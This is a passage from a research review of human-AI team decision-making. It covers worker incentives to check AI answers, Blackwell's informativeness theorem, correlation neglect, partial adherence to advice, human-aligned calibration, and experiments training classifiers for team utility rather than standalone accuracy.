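Workers who are good at checking use AI differently. A worker who can efficiently catch 45% of the AI's errors delegates the task to the 65% accurate AI and checks the answers, and the institution's payoff rises from 7.2 to 7.7. But a small improvement in checking skill can also lower the payoff. A worker with just enough skill to find delegating and checking worthwhile catches only 35% of the errors, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0. With slightly more skill, the payoff rises above 7.2.

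The institution could raise the worker's stake in the result, but the added reward can exceed the payoff it recovers. When the AI is 70% accurate, the institution would have to add about 6 to the reward for each success to get the poor checker to work by hand again, and it would regain a payoff of 1. If it can observe checking, it can reward that directly. Huang and colleagues found that a small reward for checking led more workers to check the AI's answers and reduced the range of workers for whom AI lowered the institution's payoff.

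They also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 sets of chest X-rays from an existing study. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 39% of cases and took about a third less time per case. This is the pattern the model describes, but the accuracy difference is only two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

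### Which assumptions the results need

| Result | Does the employer need to be unable to reward effort directly? | Does the worker need false beliefs? | Do worker and employer need different interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athey and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, the worker alone bears the effort |
| Bastani and Cachon | Yes | No | Yes, the worker alone bears the effort |
| Qi and Wang | No | Yes, an overestimate | No |
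| Huang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, the worker also has less at stake |

Hidden effort does harm only when the worker's and employer's interests differ. If both gained equally from a correct result and cared equally about the effort of checking, the worker would check whenever the employer wanted them to. Differing interests do harm because the employer can't see the checks and so can't pay for them. Even in Athey and colleagues' example with v = 1, the two sides agree about which option is best but not about how hard to look for it.

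Guan and colleagues (2025) also studied incentives for people who work with machines. According to Qi and Wang, Guan's team showed that the machine that is most accurate on its own may not produce the best performance for the whole system, because people's responses and strategic behaviour affect the result.

Who loses from a worker's choice can show whether it comes from false beliefs or from interests that differ from the institution's. When Huang and colleagues' poor checker correctly judges that the AI is 70% accurate, the worker gains 0.3 and the institution loses 1, so the worker has no reason to change. If the AI is only 65% accurate and the worker wrongly believes it is 70%, the worker makes the same choice but loses 0.4, and the institution loses 2.3. In that case, the worker would want better information.

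The remedies differ as well. Training people to judge the AI accurately helps in Qi and Wang's model, but it does nothing for a clerk who already knows errors are rare and has too little reason to look for them. Accuracy bonuses work less well on people who overestimate the AI. If an AI is wrong on 5% of invoices, a $20 bonus is enough to make a $1 check worthwhile, but a clerk who believes it is wrong on 1% expects to gain only $0.20 from checking. A bonus for catching planted errors avoids both problems, because the clerk's reward depends on how often the firm plants errors, not on how accurate the AI is or seems to be.

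In all of these models, the loss disappears once the AI is accurate enough. How accurate it has to be depends mainly on how serious mistakes are. In Qi and Wang's example, where a failure only wastes time, an AI that is right about a third of the time is better than none, even for a worker who overestimates it. In the invoice example, an unchecked AI has to be 97.5% accurate to match the 90% accurate AI with a paid checker when an error costs $400, and 99.975% accurate when an error costs $40,000.

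## Conditions under which better information cannot hurt

In the models where a better AI made people check too little, either the worker overestimated the AI or the worker and the employer wanted different things. This suggests an objection to the whole case for less accurate AIs. A user who meets the rational-user benchmark can't be worse off with a more informative adviser, because they can ignore the extra information. According to this objection, if a better AI harms a team, the remedy is to inform the users, train them or change their incentives rather than make the AI less accurate.

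The objection rests on a theorem, and the theorem is correct. However, it concerns information, and standalone accuracy is a different quantity.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved the theorem in the early 1950s. He defined one source as more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the truth could reproduce the second source's messages by blurring or randomly altering the first's. Suppose one program gives the clerk a category and a percentage for each invoice, and another gives the same category with only "likely" or "unlikely". If "likely" means 80% or more, the first program is more informative, because the clerk can turn its percentages into those labels but can't recover the percentages from the labels.

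Blackwell proved that a more informative source is at least as good for every rational user, whatever the decision and however bad each mistake would be. A user with the more informative source could blur its messages and then act exactly as they would have with the less informative one, so they can't end up worse off. He also proved the converse, that if source A is not at least as informative as source B, there is some decision in which a rational user would do better with B.

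The proof assumes that the user sees the messages, can respond to them in any way and can ignore them for free.

### The proof for the accept-or-solve model

In the accept-or-solve model, a rational user with an answer of calibrated confidence p gets:

payoff(p) = max{(1 + β)p − β, (1 + β)a − β − λ}

The first expression, for accepting, rises linearly with p, and the second, for solving, is constant. The graph is therefore flat up to the acceptance threshold and slopes upwards after it. This makes it convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it.

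Take a group of cases to which one AI gives confidence p. A second AI gives the same answers but splits the group in two, with confidence p₁ on a share s of the cases and p₂ on the rest. Because both AIs are calibrated and give the same answers, s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂ = p. The average payoff with the second AI is s × payoff(p₁) + (1 − s) × payoff(p₂). This is the height, at p, of the straight line between two points on the graph, so it is at least payoff(p). The same argument applies to further splits, so finer calibrated confidence never lowers the average payoff.

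With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a = 1, the user accepts answers above a threshold of 75% confidence, and accepting an answer at 80% is worth 0.60. Suppose an AI with finer-grained confidence marks half of these answers at 70% and half at 90%. The user then solves the first half themselves, which is worth 0.50, and accepts the second half, which is worth 0.80, for an average of 0.65. If the AI instead marks them at 78% and 82%, the user accepts both halves and the average stays at 0.60. A split helps only when it moves some of the cases to the other side of the threshold.

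### Accuracy and information

Accuracy is the average payoff in one particular decision, where the user must accept every answer and gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A more informative AI that always gives the most likely answer is therefore at least as accurate as a less informative one, but a more accurate AI is not necessarily more informative.

In the accept-or-solve examples, a user who has to accept everything does better with model A, while one who can solve cases by hand at λ = 0.5 does better with model B. By Blackwell's theorem, neither model is more informative than the other, so a rational user can prefer either one, depending on the payoffs.

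A less accurate AI can be more informative if its stated answer isn't its best guess. Take the 55% assistant in Li and Steyvers's dots experiment, and suppose its confidence had been a perfect guide and its wrong answers had fallen evenly on the other three colours. Anyone could keep the 55% of answers marked as sure and replace each of the others with a random pick from the three colours the assistant hadn't named. A third of these picks would be right, raising accuracy by 15 points to 70%. Adding random errors could then produce an assistant that was right 66% of the time with useless confidence. Under these assumptions, the 55% assistant was strictly more informative than the 66% one.

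### Three ways for a less accurate AI to win

It follows that a less accurate AI can leave the team better off only in three situations:

- The more accurate AI is not more informative for this user, given what the user already knows.
- The user misreads the advice or gives it the wrong weight.
- The user's goals or cost of effort differ from the team's.

The table sorts the earlier results by the reason the more accurate AI did worse.

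| Earlier result | Why the more accurate AI did worse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Models A and B; screening AIs X and Y | Not more informative | Choose or train a different AI, or move its cut-off |
| A 95% AI with scattered errors against a 90% AI with recognisable ones | Not more informative, if the user knows the pattern | Choose the predictable AI, or add a useful confidence score to the other |
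| Shopping agents that act unseen | The user receives no information from either | Train the agent for the cases people hand over, or show its output |
| Overconfident scores; an update that moves the errors; an overestimate of the AI's ability | The user misreads the advice | Correct the scores or the user's beliefs |
| Loss of trust after visible disagreements | The user misweighs the advice | Train the user, or design for the rule they follow |
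| Falling asleep at the wheel; the contracting paradox; a worker with less at stake | Goals or effort differ | Change the incentives |

Greenwood and colleagues' shopping agents are in the table because users never see their output. In the example with 16 prices, each agent chooses a different price for each state of the market. A user who saw either agent's price could work out the state of the market and, since she already knows her own need, choose the right price every time. Both agents would be equally informative to her, so one is the better delegate only because she doesn't see their choices.

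The objection is therefore strongest where the user misreads advice or gives it the wrong weight. It fails for models A and B, because their user already knows everything about both models and no training would make A as useful as B. Where the firm's and the user's incentives differ, the firm can even gain by deliberately making an AI less informative, as in Yin and colleagues' scheme of planted errors. A rational user who shares the team's goal would gain nothing from planted errors.

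### Users who misread confidence

Blackwell's guarantee covers people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that, among rules that systematically distort beliefs, Bayes' rule is the only one under which extra information never lowers a person's payoff in any decision and strictly raises it in some. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, showing that no general ranking of sources by usefulness matches their ranking by informativeness unless a person's rule is "essentially" Bayesian.

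In the accept-or-solve model, even a small distortion can cause a loss. Suppose the user reads every confidence score as ten points higher than it is, with λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a = 1 as before. One calibrated AI marks every answer at 60%. The user reads this as 70%, which is below the 75% threshold, so they solve every case and get 0.50. A finer AI gives the same answers but marks half of them at 50% and half at 70%. The user still solves the first half, but reads the second half as 80%, accepts those answers and gets 0.40 on them, so the average falls to 0.45.

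These results show that such decisions exist for people who distort evidence, but not how common those decisions are. The same user would have gained from the finer AI if it had marked the two halves at 30% and 90%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong when they combine an AI's advice with what they already know. If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Treating their agreement as independent confirmation is called correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues worked out when this mistake makes an AI's help harmful.

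In their model, a worker answers a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The worker and the AI each hold cues, which are independent and equally useful pieces of evidence. Capability increases with the number of cues held and is written τ_H for the worker and τ_A for the AI. A worker or AI with capability τ, working alone, answers correctly with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The overlap ω is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has.

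The worker adds up the evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of "yes" and the chance of "no". For independent evidence, adding log-odds is the correct way to combine it. The worker multiplies the AI's log-odds by a trust weight θ, where θ = 1 is full trust, and then adds their own. A worker who neglects the overlap entirely is right with probability:

team accuracy = Φ( (τ_H + θτ_A) / √(2[τ_H + θ(θ + 2ω)τ_A]) )

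Overlap appears only under the square root, so more overlap always lowers the team's accuracy. Kong and colleagues proved that there are two levels of AI capability at which the best arrangement changes:

- The team becomes more accurate than the worker alone when τ_A passes τ_H × (θ + 2ω − 2)/θ.
- The AI alone becomes more accurate than the team when τ_A passes τ_H × [2θ − 1 + √((2θ − 1)² + 8θω)]/(4θω).

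Below the first level, the worker does best alone (impairment). Between the two levels, the team does best (complementarity). Above the second, the AI does best alone (automation). Impairment occurs only if ω > 1 − θ/2, so a worker who fully trusts the AI is at risk only when they already have more than half of its evidence.

The example in the table has an overlap of 0.9, full trust, and a worker who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone (τ_H = 1).

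| AI's accuracy alone | Team, if the worker counts shared cues twice | Team, if the worker is rational |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% (no evidence) | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 58.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| 64.7% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 69.1% | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| 77.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 64.7%, the team performs worse, and it returns to its original performance only when the AI's accuracy reaches 73.6%. Above 76.8%, the AI alone outperforms the team. A rational worker would never do worse with a more accurate AI.

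Double-counting does harm when it is uneven. A weak AI repeats a few of the worker's cues, so a worker who double-counts gives those cues twice the weight of the rest, which distorts the total. An AI as capable as the worker repeats nine tenths of the worker's cues. Nearly all of them then count double, so their relative weights are almost right, and the worker who double-counts does as well as the rational one.

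The dip is small here, at less than one percentage point. It grows if the worker gives the AI too much weight, and with θ = 2 team accuracy falls as low as 73.3%. Distrust limits the drop, and with θ = 0.5 the lowest accuracy is 75.8%. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust is not always the right target for workers who double-count. But distrust lowers accuracy when the AI brings new evidence. With no overlap and an AI as capable as the worker, a worker who fully trusts the AI is right 84.1% of the time, while one who gives it a weight of 0.285 is right 80.9% of the time. Kong and colleagues estimated that weight from the ChatBench question-answering data. Their estimates of the overlap there were only about 0.07 and 0.13 for the two AIs, so these workers were far from the region where the AI's help lowers accuracy. The data also ruled out complete neglect of the overlap.

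Even a rational worker can do better with a less accurate AI if the more accurate one mostly shares the worker's evidence. The same worker is right 76.0% of the time alone. An AI that is also right 76.0% of the time but shares 90% of its evidence with the worker raises their accuracy to 76.6%. An AI that is right only 69.1% of the time but shares none of its evidence with the worker raises it to 80.7%. Training the worker to weigh advice better would not close this gap, because the more accurate AI adds little to what the worker already knows.

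A larger AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the worker knows. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, the share of its cues that the worker already knows is expected to equal the share of the whole pool that the worker knows, however many cues the AI has. Reducing this overlap requires deliberately training the AI on what people tend to miss.

### Advice that people follow only some of the time

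An adviser can also allow for people who won't follow all of its advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies a person who makes a series of decisions, following an algorithm's recommendation at each step with a fixed probability, called the adherence level. Otherwise, the person does what they have always done. Such algorithms usually recommend the best possible sequence of decisions, which implicitly assumes that the person always follows the advice.

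In their example, rewards in each period count half as much as in the one before. A doctor's usual treatment has a total value of 0.50. A new treatment is slightly better and raises the total to 0.55 if the doctor follows it with the right next step. But the doctor isn't used to the new treatment, and the step they would take out of habit leaves the patient permanently much worse off, with a total of −0.45.

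| Share of recommendations followed | Expected total value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

At 50% adherence, the doctor starts the new treatment half the time and then takes the wrong next step in half of those cases. The best possible recommendation does worse than none unless the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time. Below that level, a weaker adviser that recommended the usual treatment would be better. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that for any level of adherence below 100%, the loss from ignoring imperfect adherence can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem.

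People rarely follow all of a decision tool's recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profits by almost 6%. They also cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where the company adjusted its recommended box sizes for orders on which it expected workers to overrule the original advice. Workers deviated 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

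The model doesn't represent why people deviate from advice, which makes it widely applicable but pessimistic in some cases. Merchants who override a forecast because they know a product is about to take off add information in the cases where it matters. In the model, deviations are unrelated to whether the advice is good. They can still help, but only if neither the algorithm's plan nor the person's habit was the best available. If the wrong next step in the example were instead an excellent one that the algorithm had overlooked, a doctor who followed half of the advice would reach 0.775.

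### Users who have confidence of their own

Experiments have found that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated confidence scores than with calibrated ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) offered an explanation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They consider a user who has their own confidence as well as the AI's, and who often knows things the AI doesn't. They assume that a sensible user follows a monotone rule, so that if either confidence in a disease rises and the other doesn't fall, the user should not become less willing to treat it. They call such a user rational, but this is a weaker requirement than the rational-user benchmark used here.

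They proved that even when an AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, every monotone rule can fall short of the best rule. For example, a doctor is either doubtful or fairly confident that a patient has a disease, and the AI puts the chance at either 40% or 60%. The four combinations are equally common, and the table gives the share of patients in each who have the disease.

| | AI: 40% | AI: 60% |
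|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor confident | 70% | 40% |

The AI is calibrated because its predictions of 40% and 60% match the averages of the two columns. Patients are also more likely to be sick when the doctor is confident (55%) than when the doctor is doubtful (45%). But when the doctor and the AI both favour disease, most patients are healthy, perhaps because an artefact on the scan looks like disease to both.

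The best rule, though no doctor would find it natural, is to diagnose the disease when exactly one of the doctor and the AI favours it. This is right 75% of the time. The best monotone rule, which is to diagnose the disease unless both lean against it, is right 70% of the time. The more cautious rule of diagnosing it only when both favour it is right 45% of the time, which is worse than relying on the doctor alone (55%) or the AI alone (60%).

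This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem. A doctor who had the table would lose nothing from the AI's advice, but doctors don't have one, and the right rule is hard to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can occur even when the AI's confidence is the true probability given all the information available to the AI, because the doctor's confidence also depends on information the AI doesn't have.

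The proposed remedy is human alignment. An AI's confidence is aligned with a user's if the true probability of the outcome never falls when both confidences rise. A monotone decision rule can then be the best rule. Small violations of alignment cause only small losses. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, violations of up to two percentage points reduce accuracy by at most five percentage points.

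A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the AI would first ask for the doctor's confidence and then report 10%, 70%, 80% or 40%. The doctor could follow the AI's number and be right 75% of the time. However, the doctor has to form a view before seeing the advice, so the method saves them no effort.

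The evidence from people is limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks. They measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. AI advice improved people's performance on every task, but people with advice beat the AI only at recognising cities in photographs, where alignment was nearly perfect. On a task about people's incomes, the largest violation of alignment was about 30 percentage points, and people with advice scored 79.9% against the AI's 80.0%. The tasks also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to be cautious because nobody in their data did the same task with and without aligned confidence.

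They followed this up with *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) extends the theory to learning and shows that perfect alignment allows the best decision rule to be learned more efficiently.

### When software does the combining

Double counting is still a problem when software, rather than a person, takes the final step. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed software that merges a person's answer with an AI's confidence. One common method uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the person's answer and the AI's confidence are unrelated once the true answer is known.

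Suppose an AI sees everything the person sees and correctly puts the chance of one answer at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The person, who is right 80% of the time on such questions, gives the same answer. The software multiplies the odds, gets 16 to 1, and reports 94%. The true chance is still 80%, because the person had no evidence that the AI lacked. A firm that skips the second check on any answer above 90% would wrongly skip it here.

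Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this method distorts the confidence of an AI that already makes perfect use of the shared evidence, as long as the person's answers carry any information. They tested the method on about 29,000 human classifications of images, varying how extreme the AI's confidence scores were without changing its answers. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. They also tested it on skin lesions with a simulated person. When that person saw only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated AI gave the best combination, but when the person saw the same image as the AI, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination.

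So a better AI component can make a combined system worse even when no human psychology is involved. This happens because the combining rule doesn't account for the shared evidence, and a rule that did would avoid the problem.

Systems that decide whether to hand a case to a person have a different weakness. If the person knows something the system can't observe, the system can only estimate the person's average performance on cases that look the same to it. Nalisnick and colleagues show that such a system will generally hand over some cases wrongly, however well trained it is. They suggest combining the person's predictions with the system's instead when people have a lot of private information.

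### Free attention and known reliability

Training users is the obvious way to correct misreading and misweighing, but the rational-user benchmark depends on two assumptions that training may not satisfy.

One condition is that using the information takes no effort. In practice, reading a percentage and comparing it with a threshold does take effort. In the earlier example, splitting the answers marked 80% into groups of 70% and 90% raised the payoff by 0.05 per case. If the effort of using the extra detail outweighs that gain, a sensible user ignores the detail. Effort therefore reduces the benefit of better information without turning it into a loss, as long as the user can ignore it. When the user has to respond, as with the alarms and disagreements discussed earlier, an adviser that interrupts less often can be better even for a perfectly rational user. Boyacı and colleagues (2024) modelled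 a person with limited mental capacity and, according to Qi and Wang, found that machine advice can raise overall accuracy while changing the kinds of errors people make and how hard they have to think.

The benchmark also assumes that the user already knows how reliable the AI is. Suppose a user wants to find out whether answers the AI gives with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time or only 90%. In 50 answers, they should expect one error in the first case and five in the second. If they distrust the AI after three or more errors, they will wrongly distrust a well-calibrated AI about 8% of the time and wrongly trust an overconfident one about 11% of the time. With λ = 0.5, checking 50 answers offsets the value of 25 correct decisions, and the user has to start again when the developer replaces the model.

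De Véricourt and Gurkan modelled a rational person who supervises a machine and sees the true outcome only if they choose to act, as when a doctor must take a biopsy to learn whether a growth is cancerous. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the result, this person may overrule the machine indefinitely without learning how good it is. More experience doesn't help, because the person's own choices determine which outcomes they see.

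Even with a calibrated AI and a sound sense of their own ability, the doctor in the example above also needs to know how their errors and the AI's are related. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved in 2025 that, except in trivial cases, no fixed rule for combining the calibrated confidences of two or more predictors is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst of them.

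Training is therefore a realistic remedy only where users get enough feedback to learn from. Elsewhere, a buyer has good reason to compare AIs by how well the intended users perform with each one.

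## Models trained for team utility: results on datasets

A developer can also build the user's behaviour into training, so that the model learns to maximise team utility instead of its own accuracy. Bansal and colleagues tried this in 2021, and the claim that the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate is based largely on their experiments. The experiments used a formula that follows the acceptance threshold in place of human users.

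### The 2021 training experiments

Bansal and colleagues used six datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They generated two: Scenario1, with 10,000 points in clusters like those in their geometric example, and Moons, a standard test with a curved boundary. The other four contain real records. Two cover credit (German, with 1,000 people, and Fico, with 9,861), one covers 6,172 defendants who might reoffend, and one covers 21,139 patients from the MIMIC database, 13% of whom died in hospital.

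On each dataset they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network, once with log-loss, the usual training objective, and once with the team utility from the accept-or-solve model. They set λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a = 1, so the threshold was 75% and a user working alone would get a utility of 0.5. They averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

Training for team utility from scratch didn't work. A model learns through small adjustments that improve its score, but a new model with random settings has low confidence in almost every case. The simulated user therefore solves everything and gets 0.5, and small adjustments to the model don't change that score. Bansal and colleagues instead started from the finished log-loss model, which was already confident about some cases.

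They measured the outcome in two ways. Realised utility gives each case its actual payoff: 1 for accepting a right answer, −1 for accepting a wrong one and 0.5 when the person solves the case. Expected utility, which they trained on, replaces the payoff of an accepted answer with a value computed from the model's confidence. Each pair in the table lists the result of log-loss training first and team training second.

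| Dataset and model | Standalone accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1, linear | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Scenario1, network | 100% → 90.0% | 0.826 → 0.906 | 0.854 → 0.911 |
| Moons, linear | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Moons, network | 100% → 100% | 0.944 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
| MIMIC, linear | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
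| German, linear | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Fico, linear | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Recidivism, linear | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

The first row is the cleanest example of the trade-off. The linear model lost 16.5 points of accuracy on Scenario1, and the simulated team still gained 0.061 per case. (The paper's text gives the new expected utility there as 0.606, but its table implies 0.626.)

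Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, but realised utility rose in only three, all on synthetic data. The table leaves out the four networks trained on real data, which all lost realised utility too.

### Why the two measures disagree

Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a known problem in machine learning, where a gain on the training objective often doesn't improve the measure people care about. Their formula suggests a more specific cause. With β = 1, an accepted answer is worth twice the model's confidence in the correct label, minus 1.

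Suppose a model assigns 85% confidence to a group of answers and gets 85% of them right. Each right answer scores 0.70. Each wrong answer scores −0.70, because the model gave the correct label a probability of 15%. The average is 0.49, slightly less than the 0.50 for solving. But the user's actual average payoff from accepting these answers is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The formula gives a lower figure because it counts the model's doubt twice, through its errors and through its confidence.

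Training can therefore raise expected utility without improving any decision. If the model reports 100% confidence on the same answers, the expected utility of those answers rises from 0.49 to 0.70 while the real payoff stays at 0.70. If it reports less than 75%, their expected utility rises to 0.50, but the user now solves these cases and the real payoff falls to 0.50.

On Fico and recidivism, the retrained linear model became unsure about every case, so the 0.5 in the table is the utility the user would get working alone. On MIMIC, the retrained model gave more high-confidence answers, and the user's realised utility of 0.765 was close to the 0.754 they would have got by accepting every answer.

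A linear model's confidence in an answer depends on the example's distance from a single line, so it is hard to make the model more confident about one group of examples and less confident about another. This probably explains why the results moved in opposite directions on different datasets. Accepting every answer from the log-loss model would give an average utility of 0.76 on MIMIC, well above the 0.5 from solving the task, but only 0.46 on Fico and 0.34 on recidivism.

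Bansal and colleagues interpret the Fico and recidivism results as showing that an accurate classifier can leave the team worse off than a person working alone, since its expected utility was below 0.5. But its realised utility was 0.575 on Fico and 0.520 on recidivism, so the simulated team did better with the classifier than without it, and retraining removed that benefit.

The clearest gain in expected utility on real data was on MIMIC, at 0.066 for the linear model and 0.049 for the network, but realised utility fell by 0.035 and 0.029 respectively. Standalone accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the answers the user newly accepted were right less than three quarters of the time. Always predicting survival would have been right 87% of the time, so a model that leads users to accept nearly all its answers is not an attractive adviser on this dataset.

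On Scenario1, team training raised the network's realised utility from 0.854 to 0.911 but made it wrong on a tenth of the cases. After log-loss training, the network was right on every case, and its utility of 0.854 means that the user still solved about 29% of them because the confidence was below 75%. Scaling up those confidence scores would have brought team utility close to 1 with no loss of accuracy. As the earlier geometric argument implies, a model flexible enough to fit the data doesn't need to give up accuracy to gain team utility.

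### An exhaustive search

To check whether training had got stuck at a poor solution, Bansal and colleagues also cut each real dataset down to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. On five of the six datasets, the classifier with the best expected utility still had a lower realised utility than the log-loss classifier.

They then searched directly for high realised utility. On test data, the gains over log-loss were 0.068 on Scenario1, 0.034 on Moons, 0.007 on recidivism and 0.005 on MIMIC. Results on Fico and German were slightly worse than with log-loss, which they attribute to the search overfitting to chance patterns in the training data.

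Linear classifiers that are better for the team exist, but on the real data the largest gain was equivalent to seven more correct decisions per 1,000 cases. An ordinary training procedure couldn't find these classifiers, because realised utility jumps when a case crosses the threshold and stays constant otherwise. Another objective, which matched log-loss on accepted cases and was constant on the others, produced marginal gains at best.

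### Changing the user and the stakes

The gain from team training depends on the assumed user. The table shows how much it added to the expected utility of the linear models at different values of human accuracy a and mistake penalty β, with λ fixed at 0.5.

| Dataset | a = 0.8, β = 1 | a = 0.9, β = 1 | a = 1, β = 1 | a = 1, β = 3 | a = 1, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.324 | 0.248 | 0.102 | 0.020 | 0 |
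| Moons | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.008 | 0 |
| German | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.118 |
| Fico | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Recidivism | 0.073 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

A less accurate user accepts more answers. With a = 0.8, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer falls to 55%, and retraining on Fico and recidivism no longer produced models with low confidence in every prediction. All of these gains are in expected utility, so the same doubt applies to them as to the earlier gains.

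Higher penalties mostly shrank the gains, because the user then accepts only high-confidence answers (above about 92% at β = 5). The gain vanished on MIMIC, a hospital dataset, where a high penalty is the realistic assumption. The gain did not shrink on German, where expected utility at β = 5 was 0.367 with the log-loss model and 0.485 with the retrained one, but both are below the 0.5 of a user with no AI.

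### Simulated users who respond to the advice

Later computations gave simulated people strengths, weaknesses and habits of their own.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* tested several training methods on WoofNette, a set of 13,500 photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. People are good at identifying the objects but often confuse the breeds. The researchers collected 4,644 human labels for 500 of the images and used them to simulate people with realistic errors and confidence. Each simulated person follows the trust rule from the paper's model, described earlier. Working alone, they were right 65.1% of the time.

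| Training method | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Complementary, with more weight on images that people find hard | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Aligned, to agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| For team accuracy under the assumed rule | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| A system that shows whichever specialist is more confident | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained for the team was 4.9 points less accurate alone than the standard one, and its team was 1.8 points more accurate. This is a real trade-off on photographs with a modern type of network, but the researchers helped create it by stopping training once a model reached roughly human accuracy, so that the person had something to contribute.

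The much larger gain in the last row comes instead from a far more accurate AI, which combines the complementary and aligned models and is right 82.6% of the time on its own. The paper's "up to 9%" is the relative improvement from 69.1% to 75.1% with this system. The simulated people lost 7.5 points by overriding it.

Wolczynski and colleagues' selective advisor, TeamRules, is a set of if-then rules, such as one that predicts heart disease from a combination of symptoms. Training adds and removes rules to lower the team's total loss, which includes a penalty for disagreements. It uses estimates of when the expert is right and when the expert will accept contradicting advice.

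They compared TeamRules with a standard model that advises on every case and with versions of TeamRules that ignored the expert's habits, the cost of disagreements, or both. In six of the eight settings they plotted, the standard model was more accurate than the simulated expert, but it could still do harm where TeamRules did not. TeamRules advises on only some cases, so it has no standalone accuracy to compare with the standard model's. The result therefore supports choosing an advisor by its effect on the team, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer should give up.

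One of the simulated experts diagnosed men correctly 90% of the time and women, a small minority of the patients, only 60% of the time, but was 97.5% confident about both. TeamRules gave 65% of its advice about women. It focused on advice confident enough to sway the expert, and the expert accepted its advice nearly twice as often as the standard advisor's. A version that ignored the expert's habits also gave highly accurate advice about women, but the expert accepted less of it.

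In another setting, missing a case of heart disease added three times as much to the loss as a false alarm, and disagreements added nothing. When TeamRules contradicted the expert, it was right only 35% of the time. With its help, the expert made 17.6% more errors than alone, but the total loss fell because nearly all the additional errors were false alarms and the advice prevented many misses. With the standard advisor, the expert made 41.4% more errors and the total loss barely changed.

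Two of the assumptions favour advisers of this kind. Some of the simulated experts did better on the cases where the AI was weakest, which is the ideal division of labour and may not be common. Training also requires a record of how each expert responds to advice. When Wolczynski and colleagues added errors to the estimate of the expert's habits, the benefit shrank, but TeamRules still avoided most of the harm.

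Computations like these can show that, for a given type of model and a given rule of behaviour, the most accurate model differs from the best one for the team, but not that people follow the rule. On WoofNette, the same rule defined both the training objective and the test, so a model trained for it had a built-in advantage. Real users have departed from the simplest rule, which is that people take confidence at face value. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study in which confidence scores helped people whether or not they were calibrated.

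### Where language models make their mistakes

The experiments above used classifiers that a developer could retrain for one kind of user. Users of a general-purpose language model mostly share the same model, so for them the practical question is whether they can tell which of its answers to check. A natural rule is to check the answers to hard questions and accept the rest, which works if the model makes its errors on the questions where people expect them.

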